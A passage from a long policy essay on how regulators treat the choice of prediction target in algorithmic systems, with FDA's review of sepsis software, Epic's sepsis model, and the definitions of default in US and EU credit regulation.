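The more fundamental objection is that a correct prediction may not help anyone decide what to do. A college may correctly predict that a student will drop out, but tutoring won't help if the student is leaving to move to another city. The college needs to know how much its help would change the outcome, and a model trained on past dropouts doesn't estimate that. The decision can also change the outcome. If a court sets higher bail because a model predicts reoffending, the higher bail can itself make reoffending more likely.

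Kleinberg and colleagues argue that many policy problems need only a forecast, much like deciding whether to carry an umbrella. That choice depends on whether it will rain, and carrying an umbrella does not affect the weather. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues cite this example but say they found no real case in which the best intervention was clear from the prediction alone.

A stronger reply is that a model should be compared with whoever would make the decision instead. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reviews a century of comparisons between statistical rules and expert judgment. In an analysis of 136 predictions published in 2000, the rules were more accurate by at least about five percentage points in 46% of cases, the two were about equal in 48%, and experts were clearly better in less than 6%. Even a very simple rule can do well. In the 1920s, the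 sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois parolees by counting how many of 21 favorable factors each man had. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 factors committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess wanted a more liberal parole system and hoped his method would be fairer than the existing one.

Recht attributes this record to the design of the studies, which fix an outcome in advance, give the expert and the rule the same data, and compare their average scores. Among people whose data are identical, the best prediction depends only on how often the outcome occurs. A statistical rule estimates that frequency, so it wins "almost by definition". The comparisons show that experts are worse at predicting the chosen outcome, but they do not test whether it was the right outcome to choose.

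However, a judge or doctor who works without a model also has some idea of risk or need, and nobody can plot that idea by group or retrain it. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that human judgment doesn't require even a vague statement of goals. The 2019 study could identify cost as the problem because the software had a definite target. This is a good reason to prefer a model with a stated and tested target to unaided judgment, at least when the decision depends on a forecast. It is a weaker reason to prefer a model whose target nobody has examined. Organizations can also use published rules instead of either. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues cite evidence that, for a range of tasks, a simple formula that staff can work out by hand is about as accurate as machine learning.

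They would put the burden of proof on developers to justify a system before using it. The *Playbook* more modestly proposes that regulators have companies list their algorithms and then compare the ideal and actual target of each to decide which to investigate first. Either approach would require a regulator to ask what a model predicts and why, as well as how accurately.

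## What medical-device regulators ask about ground truth

FDA already asks some developers to explain and defend their ground-truth labels. It reviews medical devices, which can consist entirely of software, before companies may sell them in the US. A company with a new type of low- or moderate-risk device can file a *De Novo* request, which, if granted, creates a new class of device with its own rules. A company whose device resembles one already on sale can instead file a *510(k)* notification, arguing that the two are "substantially equivalent". High-risk devices need a fuller application, which very few AI products have gone through.

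### The draft guidance on reference standards

FDA gives its general advice on labels in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, draft guidance that it published for comment in January 2025. It is unclear whether FDA has since finalized the guidance or changed this advice. Even final guidance would not bind companies, because FDA uses "should" in such documents to mean a recommendation.

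FDA defines a reference standard as the "best available representative truth" about each patient's condition. A company may use the standard to train a device, to test it, or both. FDA says that evidence from current medical and regulatory practice validates a standard. It adds that the standard "should reflect the clinical task", such as classifying a disease or tracing an outline on a scan.

The company should then report how it established the standard, how uncertain the standard is, and how it handled cases with an ambiguous or missing result. If clinicians supplied the labels, FDA also asks how many there were, what their qualifications were, what information they had, which grading protocol they followed and how the company combined their answers. The company should measure how much clinicians differ from each other, or from their own earlier readings, and assess whether that variation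 is normal for the task.

These questions are useful, but most concern reliability, meaning whether different people applying the standard would reach the same answer. In the knee X-ray example described earlier, a company that trained a model to reproduce radiologists' Kellgren-Lawrence grades could answer them by reporting that its radiologists were experienced and usually agreed, and by citing the grades' decades of use as evidence from current practice. Those answers would not reveal that the grades miss features of the X-ray that help explain why Black patients report more pain.

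The sentence about the clinical task could be read more broadly. If a company wanted to sell the knee model for choosing surgical patients, an FDA reviewer could object that the grade does not reflect that task. But FDA's examples describe the form of a device's output, such as a class or an outline, rather than the decision a doctor will make with it, and a grade clearly reflects the task of grading. How much the sentence requires therefore depends on how the company describes the product's use and how strictly the reviewer reads the sentence.

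FDA also asks for results by subgroup and discusses how bias can enter a model. In one of its examples, the photographs of melanomas include a ruler, so the model learns to look for rulers. In another, the training data contain too few people from some groups. Neither example involves a reference standard that is less accurate for one group, which was the problem with medical spending. Comparing a device's accuracy across groups will not expose that problem, because every comparison uses the same standard.

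For some types of device, FDA specifies a suitable reference standard in separate guidance or in binding rules. Companies can also ask the agency's reviewers about a standard before they apply.

### How Sepsis ImmunoScore got its labels

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which a patient's organs begin to fail. It is hard to diagnose as it develops, so any model that predicts it depends heavily on how the developer decides who had it. In April 2024, the FDA granted Prenosis's De Novo request for Sepsis ImmunoScore, the first AI software for sepsis that the agency had authorized.

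Doctors use the software when they suspect sepsis and order a blood culture. It takes up to 22 inputs, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, and returns a score from 0 to 100 and one of four risk categories. *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, from the medical-software consultancy Innolitics, reproduces FDA's public summary of its decision.

The target was whether the patient had sepsis, or would develop it within 24 hours, under an international consensus definition called Sepsis-3. A patient meets this definition if an infection is making their organs fail. Doctors measure organ failure with the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), and the patient's score must rise by at least two points.

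Prenosis tested the model at three hospitals that had supplied none of its training patients. Three physicians from each patient's own hospital reviewed the whole medical record without seeing the model's score. When they could not tell whether infection had caused the organ failure, they marked the case "indeterminate", but they still had to choose between septic and not septic. The AUROC was 0.81 when Prenosis used the majority's verdict and 0.84 when it used only the patients on whom all three physicians agreed. Both were above the goal of 0.75 that the company had set in advance.

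#### How far the physicians agreed

The results tables cover 698 patients under the majority rule but only 530 on whom the physicians were unanimous, which implies that they split on about a quarter of patients. They seem to have disagreed more often about the most important cases, the patients with sepsis. The majority found sepsis within 24 hours in 151 patients, but all three physicians agreed on only 84. The AUROC was higher among unanimous cases, as one would expect if those cases were easier. A company that reported only that figure would be showing how well its model performs on a simpler problem.

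FDA recommends using physicians from other institutions, because a hospital's own doctors may share its habits of diagnosis. Prenosis therefore had panels reconsider 70 of the patients. A panel of physicians from other hospitals, working from extracts of the records, agreed with the original panel on 68 of them (97%). Two panels that each labeled 22% of patients septic at random would agree on about 66%, so this is strong agreement. Panels can agree this often even though their members frequently split, because a majority verdict can stay the same when one physician dissents.

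This level of agreement is good evidence that the local doctors had not distorted the labels, but it cannot show that Sepsis-3 was the right definition, because both panels applied it.

The file also contains more direct evidence of validity. None of the 232 patients in the low-risk category died in the hospital, compared with 6 of the 33 in the very-high-risk category. Death does not depend on how physicians interpret a chart, so this suggests that the score identifies dangerous illness and not merely a pattern that doctors call sepsis. Higher categories also had more transfers to intensive care, although clinicians base transfers on many of the same signs that the model uses.

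FDA's review also covered the timing of the target. Of the 151 septic patients, 99 already had sepsis when the software would have returned its result, and 52 developed it later. A model could do well on the combined group by recognizing sepsis that was already present. The file therefore contains separate analyses of the two groups, and in both, higher risk categories contained a larger share of septic patients. The developers say they chose the combined target in consultation with FDA because doctors treat both groups in much the same way.

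#### Different labels for training and testing

Software, not physicians, assigned at least some of the labels used to train the model. FDA's summary describes two labeling methods used during development, a software version of the Sepsis-3 rules and a chart review by three physicians. The developers report that software labeled the 2,366 training patients and physicians adjudicated the patients used for validation. The two accounts would agree if the physicians' review during development covered only the separate patients on whom Prenosis checked and tuned the model.

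Software can find a blood culture and a rising SOFA score in a record, but it cannot easily determine whether one explains the other. Suppose a patient with pneumonia also has kidney failure caused by a drug. A simple rule would label the patient septic, but a physician might not. The developers reported that 32% of training patients had sepsis under the automated rule, compared with 22% of test patients under physicians' review. The rule may have labeled more patients septic than physicians would have, but the hospitals also differed between the two groups.

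Prenosis in effect used the "bridging" strategy described earlier. It trained its model on automated labels, which were easy to produce, and tested it against better ones. Unlike a test against more automated labels, this one had a reasonable chance of revealing any serious errors the model had learned from the automated rule.

#### What "clinically justified" requires

FDA (2024) wrote some of these expectations into its order, which sets seven "special controls" that ImmunoScore and any later device of the same type must meet. The company's method of establishing ground truth "must be clinically justified", and study protocols must describe how people adjudicated the labels in both the training and the test data. The product's labeling must also describe the ground truth, so a hospital can find out what the score predicts before using it.

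Unlike the draft guidance, these requirements are binding, and they apply to the choice of ground truth separately from accuracy, so a high AUROC alone does not satisfy them. But FDA did not write Sepsis-3 into the rule or say what counts as a clinical justification. The agency can therefore accept a better definition if doctors develop one, but two companies could also justify different definitions and sell "sepsis" scores that identify different patients.

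FDA recorded a reservation about who the physicians in Prenosis's adjudication were, but not about Sepsis-3, the definition they used. Sepsis-3 was fairly easy to defend because an international group of experts had agreed on it. A company with a less established target would better test how much the rule requires.

### Epic's sepsis model

Hospitals adopted a much more common sepsis model without this kind of review. Epic Systems' electronic health-record software includes an optional model that repeatedly scores patients' risk of sepsis. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* reported that 170 hospitals and care providers had implemented it since 2017. The model did not have to undergo FDA review first, and no formal system monitored its performance across sites.

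For the first version of its sepsis model, Epic counted a patient as a case if the hospital had billed for sepsis. It dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Karandeep Singh, then at the University of Michigan, objected to both choices in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, saying that hospitals and departments bill differently and that clinicians sometimes miss sepsis altogether. A model trained this way learns to predict which cases clinicians will recognize and when.

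This is a poor target for a warning system. It would label a patient healthy if nobody noticed or billed for their sepsis. An alert shortly before a doctor ordered antibiotics would count as a success, even if the doctor was already worried. The first version also used antibiotics as an input, so treating suspected sepsis could raise a patient's score.

#### The 2021 test at Michigan

Andrew Wong, Singh and colleagues tested the model in 2021 on nearly 40,000 hospitalizations at the university's medical center. They used a definition of sepsis closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. They found an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model raised an alert for nearly one in five patients, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

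Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. UnitedHealth made a similar point about its health score. Some of the drop at Michigan probably had other causes, though. The researchers changed the definition and the treatment of late scores at the same time, and they tested the model on one medical center's patients. Across more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, the original model was also less accurate where sepsis was more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

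#### The second version

Epic replaced the target in its next version, released in 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022) reports that the company said it had changed its definition of sepsis to match the international consensus. Development began in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan study came out, so the study cannot have prompted the work, though it may have influenced it.

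The second version is better at predicting Sepsis-3. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The second version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the first version's from 0.65 to 0.84. With each set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged by the second version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first.

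We can't tell how much of this improvement came from the new target, because Epic also changed the type of algorithm and let each hospital retrain the model on its own patients. The researchers also judged both versions against Sepsis-3, which only the newer one was trained to predict. To isolate the effect of the target, someone would have to train the same version once on each definition, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with cost and illness.

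Epic has cited the four-system study in reply to criticism. Responding to a meta-analysis of its models, the company told TechTarget that most of the research covered first-generation versions. But in August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 organizations still used the original sepsis model, while 95 organizations, with 731 hospitals, used the new one.

#### One model, three definitions

Adopting Sepsis-3 did not settle what should count as sepsis. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), Dutta, McMurry and colleagues ran the second version at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in 2024 without showing clinicians its scores. They compared its predictions with three established definitions across the same 198,494 encounters.

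| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research and model development | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 (Medicare) | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event (CDC) | Public health surveillance | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 |

The model was trained to predict Sepsis-3, but its AUROC was highest for Medicare's definition. The higher AUROC does not make Medicare's definition a better target. Fewer than half as many encounters met it as met Sepsis-3, perhaps because the patients who meet it are more obviously ill. A hospital that chose its definition by AUROC might therefore miss many patients who are septic under Sepsis-3.

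The new target may still depend partly on clinicians' suspicions. When Dutta and colleagues kept only the predictions made before the first order for a lactic acid test, a common step when clinicians suspect sepsis, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. It did not fall when they used the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics as the cutoff. The results leave some doubt about how much warning the model gives clinicians who do not yet suspect sepsis.

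Epic eventually adopted a better-supported definition without the FDA's involvement, but by then hospitals had been using the first version for years. Outside researchers did not publish a multicenter test of its replacement until 2026. ImmunoScore, by contrast, had to pass a test against physicians' judgments at hospitals that had not supplied its training data before Prenosis could sell it.

### What the public summaries of cleared devices contain

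The ImmunoScore file is unusually informative. Three studies of FDA's public records suggest that an outsider could learn much less about most AI devices.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined the summaries of 691 devices that FDA had cleared by July 2023. The summaries for 323 devices (46.7%) did not describe the study design. Only six summaries reported a randomized trial, and three reported patient outcomes, such as survival. Fewer than a quarter gave the device's sensitivity, the share of true cases it catches.

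*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) covered 903 devices listed by August 2024. FDA's documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 of them (55.9%) and stated that there had been none for 218. For the rest, they did not mention whether the company had done one. The documents specified whether the study was retrospective, prospective or randomized for only 246 devices, about half of the 505 and 27% of the total. Lin and colleagues found a higher share, partly because they used broader categories of design that included software validation.

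*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) looked beyond the summaries to registered trials and journal articles. Of the 1,357 devices that FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025, it could link 34 to a registered trial. In 28 of those trials, the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another substitute for patients' health. Three measured workflow or other processes, and three measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function.

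More than three devices have probably been tested in this way. The researchers found trials through links in FDA's summaries, so they would have missed any that were not linked, and their automated search for articles may have missed others. They also acknowledge that missing public evidence does not prove weak oversight, because FDA has some unpublished monitoring information. Their example of an algorithm failing in practice is Epic's model, which missed 67% of sepsis cases in the Michigan study. That model had not gone through FDA clearance, so its failure is better evidence of what can happen without review than of what happens after it.

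An accuracy study measures how often a device agrees with the reference standard. Patient outcomes can test the standard itself, because a trial that compares patients treated with and without the device can show whether that agreement helps them.

Not every device needs a trial. If a program outlines the heart on a scan in place of a technician, comparing its outlines with experts' drawings may be enough. Radiology accounts for 78% of the devices in the 2026 count, and some of that software does routine work like this. The lack of trials is more worrying for risk scores, because the outcome a score predicts influences who receives treatment.

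None of the three studies recorded how companies established ground truth or why they chose it. Their figures show that the public can learn little about how most devices were tested, but not how often FDA questioned a target. To find that out, someone would have to search the files for reference standards, and many of the summaries may not contain enough detail.

### Clearance by similarity

Almost all AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, including 877 of the 903 that Windecker and colleagues studied. The new device must have the same intended use as an earlier one, which FDA calls the *predicate*. Any new technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. FDA accepts a device without AI as the predicate for one that uses it.

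Comparing new devices with cleared ones could keep an old target in use. Suppose FDA clears a program that reproduces radiologists' grades of knee arthritis. A second company that wants to show its program is equivalent has a good reason to test it against the same grades. If its program predicted patients' pain instead, the results would be hard to compare with the first program's, and FDA might ask whether the product had a different use. A third company would have the same incentive. Each program could be more accurate than the last without anyone reconsidering whether to predict the grade. Guerdan and colleagues found that data scientists often borrow targets for convenience, and the clearance process could also give companies a legal reason to do so.

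There is little direct evidence that this happens. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that gaps in evidence pass along chains of predicates, and Lin and colleagues cite research showing that a third of AI devices cleared through the 510(k) route trace back to devices without AI. Neither group followed a reference standard from one device to the next. A researcher could match each device to its predicate and record which labels the two companies used, where the summaries include them.

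On April 30, 2026, the FDA cleared a second sepsis device, made by Bayesian Health, as substantially equivalent to an earlier product (FDA, 2026). That product was almost certainly ImmunoScore. Innolitics' *Software Device To Aid In The Prediction Or Diagnosis Of Sepsis* lists only these two devices in the sepsis class, and *FDA Greenlights Sepsis Deterioration Alerts Platform*, a news article from the training company AI CERTs, also names ImmunoScore as the basis for the decision.

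But the two products serve different patients. ImmunoScore is for people whose doctors have already ordered a blood culture. Bayesian Health's officials say theirs is the first cleared AI device to detect sepsis before clinicians suspect it, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*.

A sepsis definition that works for patients eligible for ImmunoScore may not work for hospital patients in general. Software versions of Sepsis-3 typically use a culture or antibiotics as a sign of possible infection. Everyone eligible for ImmunoScore has had a culture ordered, but a hospital patient whose sepsis nobody suspected might have had neither. The software would label that patient healthy, and these are the patients it is most important for an early warning system to find. The software's labels would be selective, like the celiac test results described earlier.

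Physicians reviewing complete records could catch some of these cases. FDA's finding of equivalence does not by itself show whether Bayesian Health used such a review or which definition of sepsis it chose. The special controls offer some protection because they apply to every device in the class, so Bayesian Health had to justify its own ground truth and could not simply cite ImmunoScore's labels. In a class without such a rule, regulators might pay less attention to a target taken from another device.

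### Software that FDA does not review

FDA can ask about ground truth only when a product is legally a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes several kinds of health software from that category, and two of the exclusions matter for predictive models.

One exclusion from FDA's device requirements covers clinical decision support, software that helps health professionals decide how to prevent, diagnose or treat a condition. To qualify, the software must use medical information such as patient records, must not analyze medical images or signals, and must give its recommendations to a professional. It must also let the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. Among other changes, it said it did not intend to enforce device requirements against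 some software that offers only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

Sepsis models show that this line can be hard to apply. In the 2022 version of the guidance, FDA's examples of devices included software that detects sepsis from patient data and alerts a clinician. Epic's model resembles that description, but the class FDA created for sepsis software contains only the products from Prenosis and Bayesian Health.

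The other exclusion covers administrative support for health care facilities. The statute's examples include population health management and "analysis of historical claims data to predict future utilization or cost-effectiveness", which comes close to describing the health score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. A vendor can say that such a score helps a hospital allocate places in a program and does not diagnose or treat anyone. FDA may therefore never review it, even though the score affects which patients get a dedicated nurse. New York State regulators, not FDA, wrote to UnitedHealth about its score.

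A vendor that sold the same software as a way to detect serious illness would find it harder to call the software administrative. If FDA then applied a rule like the one for sepsis devices, the vendor would have to justify, on clinical grounds, using cost as the ground truth for illness. The 2019 findings would make that very hard. A vendor that openly sells the software as a predictor of cost can probably avoid having to justify that choice to FDA at all.

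## How credit regulators treat the definition of default

A US lender can start using a credit model without telling any regulator how it defines default. FDA clears sepsis software in advance, but no agency does this for credit models, and most lenders write their own definitions. Bank examiners can still review that choice, and fair lending law can still apply to it, but federal agencies loosened both forms of oversight in 2026.

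### Sorting past loans into good and bad

To build a credit model, a lender labels each loan in a file of past loans good or bad. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many banks, describes the usual practice for credit cards in *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of its examination manual that dates from March 2007. According to the chapter, the definition of good and bad differs among banks, and it differs most between prime lenders, whose customers have strong credit histories, and subprime lenders, whose customers do not. On a prime card, an account is normally bad if the customer has been at least 90 days late, has a history of late payment or has an adverse public record, or if the bank has *charged off* the debt, meaning recorded it as a loss. A good account has enough history to judge and little or no late payment.

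A default definition has three parts. The overdue threshold is how late a borrower must be for the loan to count as bad. The observation window is how long the lender follows each loan before labeling it. The third part is a rule for handling *indeterminate* accounts, which are too late to count as good but not late enough to count as bad. For example, an account that was 60 days late once and otherwise paid on time might be indeterminate. Developers commonly leave such accounts out of the training data.

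A high threshold, such as 90 days late, identifies more serious delinquency but leaves fewer bad loans to learn from. The FDIC says there is no fixed rule, but that developers normally want at least 1,000 bad accounts. Suppose 2% of a lender's 40,000 past loans became 90 days late and 3.5% became 60 days late. The lender would have 800 bad loans under the 90-day definition and 1,400 under the 60-day definition. It may choose 60 days just to get enough bad loans, much as Allegheny County's developers rejected children's deaths as a target because there were too few.

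The length of the window involves a similar compromise. FICO scores, the best-known US credit scores, rank people by how likely they are to become seriously delinquent within 24 months. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told its examiners in *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) that borrowers' creditworthiness may not become apparent until 18 to 24 months after they get a loan. With a 12-month window, a loan that fails in month 15 counts as good. But a longer window forces the lender to learn from older loans, which it may have made in a different economy or to different kinds of customers.

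Leaving indeterminate accounts out of the training data gives a model clearer examples. If the lender also leaves them out of the test data, the model will probably look more accurate than it is, because borderline cases are the hardest to predict. Prenosis's sepsis model likewise had a higher AUROC on the patients all three physicians agreed about.

#### One loan under six definitions

In an invented example, a borrower has a three-year loan with monthly payments of $350. She misses the payments due in months 10 and 11 and catches up in month 12, when the older payment is 61 days late. In month 18 she loses her job and stops paying again. She catches up in month 21, when the oldest missed payment is 95 days late, and makes every later payment on time. The lender gets back all its money with interest.

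| Definition of a bad loan | Label for this loan |
|---|---|
| At least 90 days late at any time in the first 24 months | Bad |
| At least 90 days late at any time in the first 12 months | Good |
| At least 60 days late at any time in the first 12 months | Bad |
| At least 90 days late in the first 12 months, with loans 30 to 89 days late treated as indeterminate | None |
| At least 90 days late on the last day of month 24 | Good |
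| Charged off in the first 24 months | Good |

Every row has the same payment record, and each label correctly applies its definition. A lender could defend any of these definitions, but what a model learns about this borrower depends on which one its training data uses.

The definition of default can also create or remove a gap between groups. Suppose a lender has made 1,000 loans to each of two groups. In group A, 60 borrowers fall 90 days behind and 45 of them never catch up. In group B, 90 fall 90 days behind, perhaps because people in this group have less savings to live on between jobs, and again 45 never catch up. Under the 90-day definition, the default rate is 6% in group A and 9% in group B. If the lender counts only the loans that borrowers never bring up to date, the rate is 4.5% in both groups.

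The 90-day label is biased against group B if the lender wants to know who will eventually repay, because it overstates the risk of lending to that group. It is not biased if the lender wants to know who will pay on time, since group B does pay late more often.

### Predicting profit instead of default

Lenders can also predict how much money a customer will make them. Credit bureaus sell revenue scores, which rank people by the net revenue they are likely to generate in the first 12 months of a new card, according to OCC's *Credit Card Lending*, a handbook for examiners. A simple formula shows how this changes the order of applicants:

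expected profit = (1 − *p*)*R* − *pL* − *k*,

where *p* is the probability of default, *R* is the revenue from a customer who does not default, *L* is the loss from one who does, and *k* is the cost of running the account. The four applicants below are invented, and *k* is $30 for each of them.

| Applicant | Probability of default | Revenue if no default | Loss if default | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
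| 1. Pays in full every month | 1% | $40 | $2,000 | −$10 |
| 2. Carries a small balance | 3% | $160 | $2,500 | $50 |
| 3. Carries a large balance | 6% | $600 | $4,000 | $294 |
| 4. Carries a large balance and is often late | 12% | $700 | $4,000 | $106 |

A lender that rejects anyone with a default risk above 5% will approve applicants 1 and 2. A lender that approves anyone with a positive expected profit will approve everyone except applicant 1, the safest of the four. Relaxing the limit on default risk could not produce this second result, because any limit that lets in applicant 4 also lets in applicant 1. The lender would need a different target or a second score to change how the applicants are ranked.

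The OCC described much the same strategy in 1997. In its example, a bank combines a credit score with a score that predicts who will carry a large balance. The bank denies some people with high credit scores because they pay in full each month, and approves some with low credit scores because they are likely to keep a balance. The OCC did not object, but advised the bank to adjust its monitoring reports to cover both scores.

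The two kinds of score also cover different time periods. A customer who pays a lot of interest for a year and then defaults in month 15 would count as a success for a 12-month revenue score and a failure for a 24-month default score. Neither target measures whether the loan was good for the customer. Someone who struggles with interest payments for years can be very profitable for the lender without ever defaulting.

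### What Regulation B leaves to the lender

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B, which sets four conditions a credit scoring system must meet to qualify as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound."

- **Comparison.** Developers base it on a comparison of creditworthy and noncreditworthy applicants who applied within a reasonable preceding period.
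- **Purpose.** They develop it to evaluate creditworthiness with respect to the lender's legitimate business interests. These include, but are not limited to, minimizing bad debt losses and operating expenses "in accordance with the creditor's business judgment".
- **Method.** They develop and validate it using accepted statistical principles.
- **Upkeep.** The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it as necessary to maintain its predictive ability.

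The first two conditions concern the target, but they leave almost every decision about it to the lender. Regulation B does not set an overdue threshold or an observation window, or mention indeterminate accounts. The borrower in the six-definition example could be creditworthy at one bank and noncreditworthy at another, and both banks would comply. The last two conditions concern how well the system predicts the outcome the lender has chosen.

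The reference to business interests might even allow a profit target, since avoiding bad debt is only one of the interests it covers. But a developer who sorted past customers purely by profit would have some trouble meeting the first condition. Few people would call Applicant 1 in the profit example noncreditworthy, because she almost always repays.

The first condition also refers to applicants, but lenders have only selective labels, which cover people who received loans. Developers usually use *reject inference*, making assumptions about how rejected applicants would have performed. The FDIC explains that lending to rejected applicants just to improve the model would be too expensive. A rejected applicant's label is therefore often a guess about whether the person would have met the lender's definition.

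A system that does not meet the definition is still legal. BankersOnline's *Credit scoring systems under Reg B* explains that the definition matters only for whether the system may consider an applicant's age. A system that qualifies can score age, provided it does not count age against applicants who are 62 or older. Any other system is "judgmental" under Regulation B and can use age only to assess a specific element of creditworthiness. A lender that leaves age out of its model does not need to meet the four conditions.

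### European banks use a default definition written by regulators

Bank-capital rules in the European Union define default instead of leaving the definition to each bank. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that can absorb losses, and regulators require more of it for riskier loans. With its supervisor's permission, a bank can calculate its requirement using its own models, which estimate each borrower's probability of default over one year. If banks chose their own definitions, a bank could lower its estimated risk, and therefore its required capital, by counting fewer borrowers as defaulted.

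Article 178 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation defines default. A borrower defaults when they are more than 90 days past due on a material debt, or when the bank considers them unlikely to pay in full unless the bank takes steps such as seizing collateral. A separate regulation specifies what is material. For consumer loans, the overdue amount must normally exceed both a fixed sum of no more than €100 and 1% of what the borrower owes the bank.

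The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that writes detailed banking standards, settled many of the remaining questions in guidelines that took effect in 2021. They cover how to count days past due, which signs suggest that a borrower is unlikely to pay, and when a default ends. A borrower who catches up generally stays in default for at least three more months, or a year if the bank restructured the loan because of the borrower's financial difficulty.

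Under these rules, the borrower in the six-definition example defaulted in month 21, when her oldest missed payment passed 90 days. The European bank could not wait for a charge-off before counting her as a default, check her status only on the last day of month 24, or treat her as indeterminate.

The rules still leave room for judgment about which borrowers are unlikely to pay, and a bank can train a separate model on another target to decide whom to approve. However, the same regulation requires the bank's internal ratings to play an essential role in approving credit, so the official definition of default must have some influence on its lending decisions.

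The main advantage of the European approach is that outsiders know what "default" means and can compare banks. Regulators also debated the definition in public, but they wrote it to measure banks' risk consistently, not to treat applicants fairly. If a 90-day rule overstates the risk of lending to people with little savings who eventually repay, it will do so at every bank that uses the definition.

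US agencies also defined default when they introduced internal capital models for the largest banks in 2007. They set it at 180 days past due for home loans and credit cards and 120 days for most other consumer loans. The difference in approach therefore depends partly on how a model is used. Regulators have defined the target for models used to set bank capital, but US regulators have let lenders choose it for models used to decide who gets credit. The FDIC notes that a bank's definition of "bad" for scoring need not match the one it uses for accounting.

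### What bank examiners review

US bank supervisors have published guidance on credit scoring since at least 1997, and most of it concerns whether a model still predicts well. The OCC's 1997 bulletin mentions the prediction target in passing, stating that models for new applicants apply "the bank's definition of good and bad accounts". It equates bad accounts with serious delinquencies but gives no rule for setting the definition.

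The OCC bulletin's test of validity takes the definition of "bad" as given. In one example, a score of 200 corresponded to 60 good accounts for each bad one when the model was developed, but only 30 some time later. The OCC still treats the model as a valid predictor because higher scores continue to go with better odds. A bank could define "bad" poorly and pass this test, as long as the model continued to rank customers by that definition.

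The OCC also used scores as a measure of creditworthiness when it looked for discrimination. If a bank relies only on scores, the bulletin treats two applicants with different scores as not "similarly situated", so giving them different results is not unequal treatment. An applicant who thought the target was unfair could not use this comparison to challenge it, because the comparison takes the score as given.

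The FDIC tells examiners to test a bank's model validation work selectively. Examiners have never been responsible for validating the models themselves. The FDIC also suggests a quick check of whether late payment becomes more common as scores indicate higher risk. This check would reveal a model that had stopped working, but not a badly chosen threshold or window for defining default.

#### From the 2011 guidance to SR 26-2

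In 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued joint guidance on "model risk", which the FDIC adopted in 2017. The guidance covered all kinds of models and became the main standard for large banks. On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), known as SR 26-2. At the same time, the OCC rescinded its 1997 bulletin on credit scoring (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

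The new guidance gives a bank's reviewers some grounds to question a model's target. Reviewers are to assess the model's *conceptual soundness*, which includes "key modeling choices, assumptions, qualitative judgments, and data selection". The agencies do not mention the default definition, but it seems clearly to be a key modeling choice. The agencies also say that development generally begins with a clear statement of purpose. A reviewer could ask, for example, why a model whose stated purpose is to avoid unpaid debts predicts 60-day lateness.

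The agencies warn that even a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if a bank misuses it. Their guidance also covers models that a bank buys, and calls for the bank to understand the design of a vendor's product and the data behind it. A bank that follows this advice should at least learn what the vendor's score predicts.

The reference to modeling choices is a modest improvement on earlier guidance. On reviewing a model's design, the 2011 guidance and the FDIC's 2007 chapter both focus mainly on its methods and the variables selected. "Variables" could include the target, but most readers would probably think first of the inputs.

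Two other features make it less likely that anyone will use this opening to question a target. The first is the definition of model risk. The 2011 guidance defined it as the potential for "adverse consequences" from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs, including financial loss, poor decisions or damage to the bank's reputation. The 2026 definition covers only "adverse financial consequences". If a target leads a bank to reject people who would have repaid, the bank loses their interest payments, which is a financial consequence. The harm to the rejected applicants counts only if it costs the bank money, for instance through a lawsuit.

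The agencies also do not enforce the guidance, and state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The earlier guidance, from 2011, was not binding either, and rules that the agencies adopted in 2021 already prevented examiners from criticizing a bank merely for departing from guidance. Examiners can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. A default definition that hides losses might qualify as unsafe, but if a definition serves the bank well and disadvantages some applicants, examiners could act only if it violated a law.

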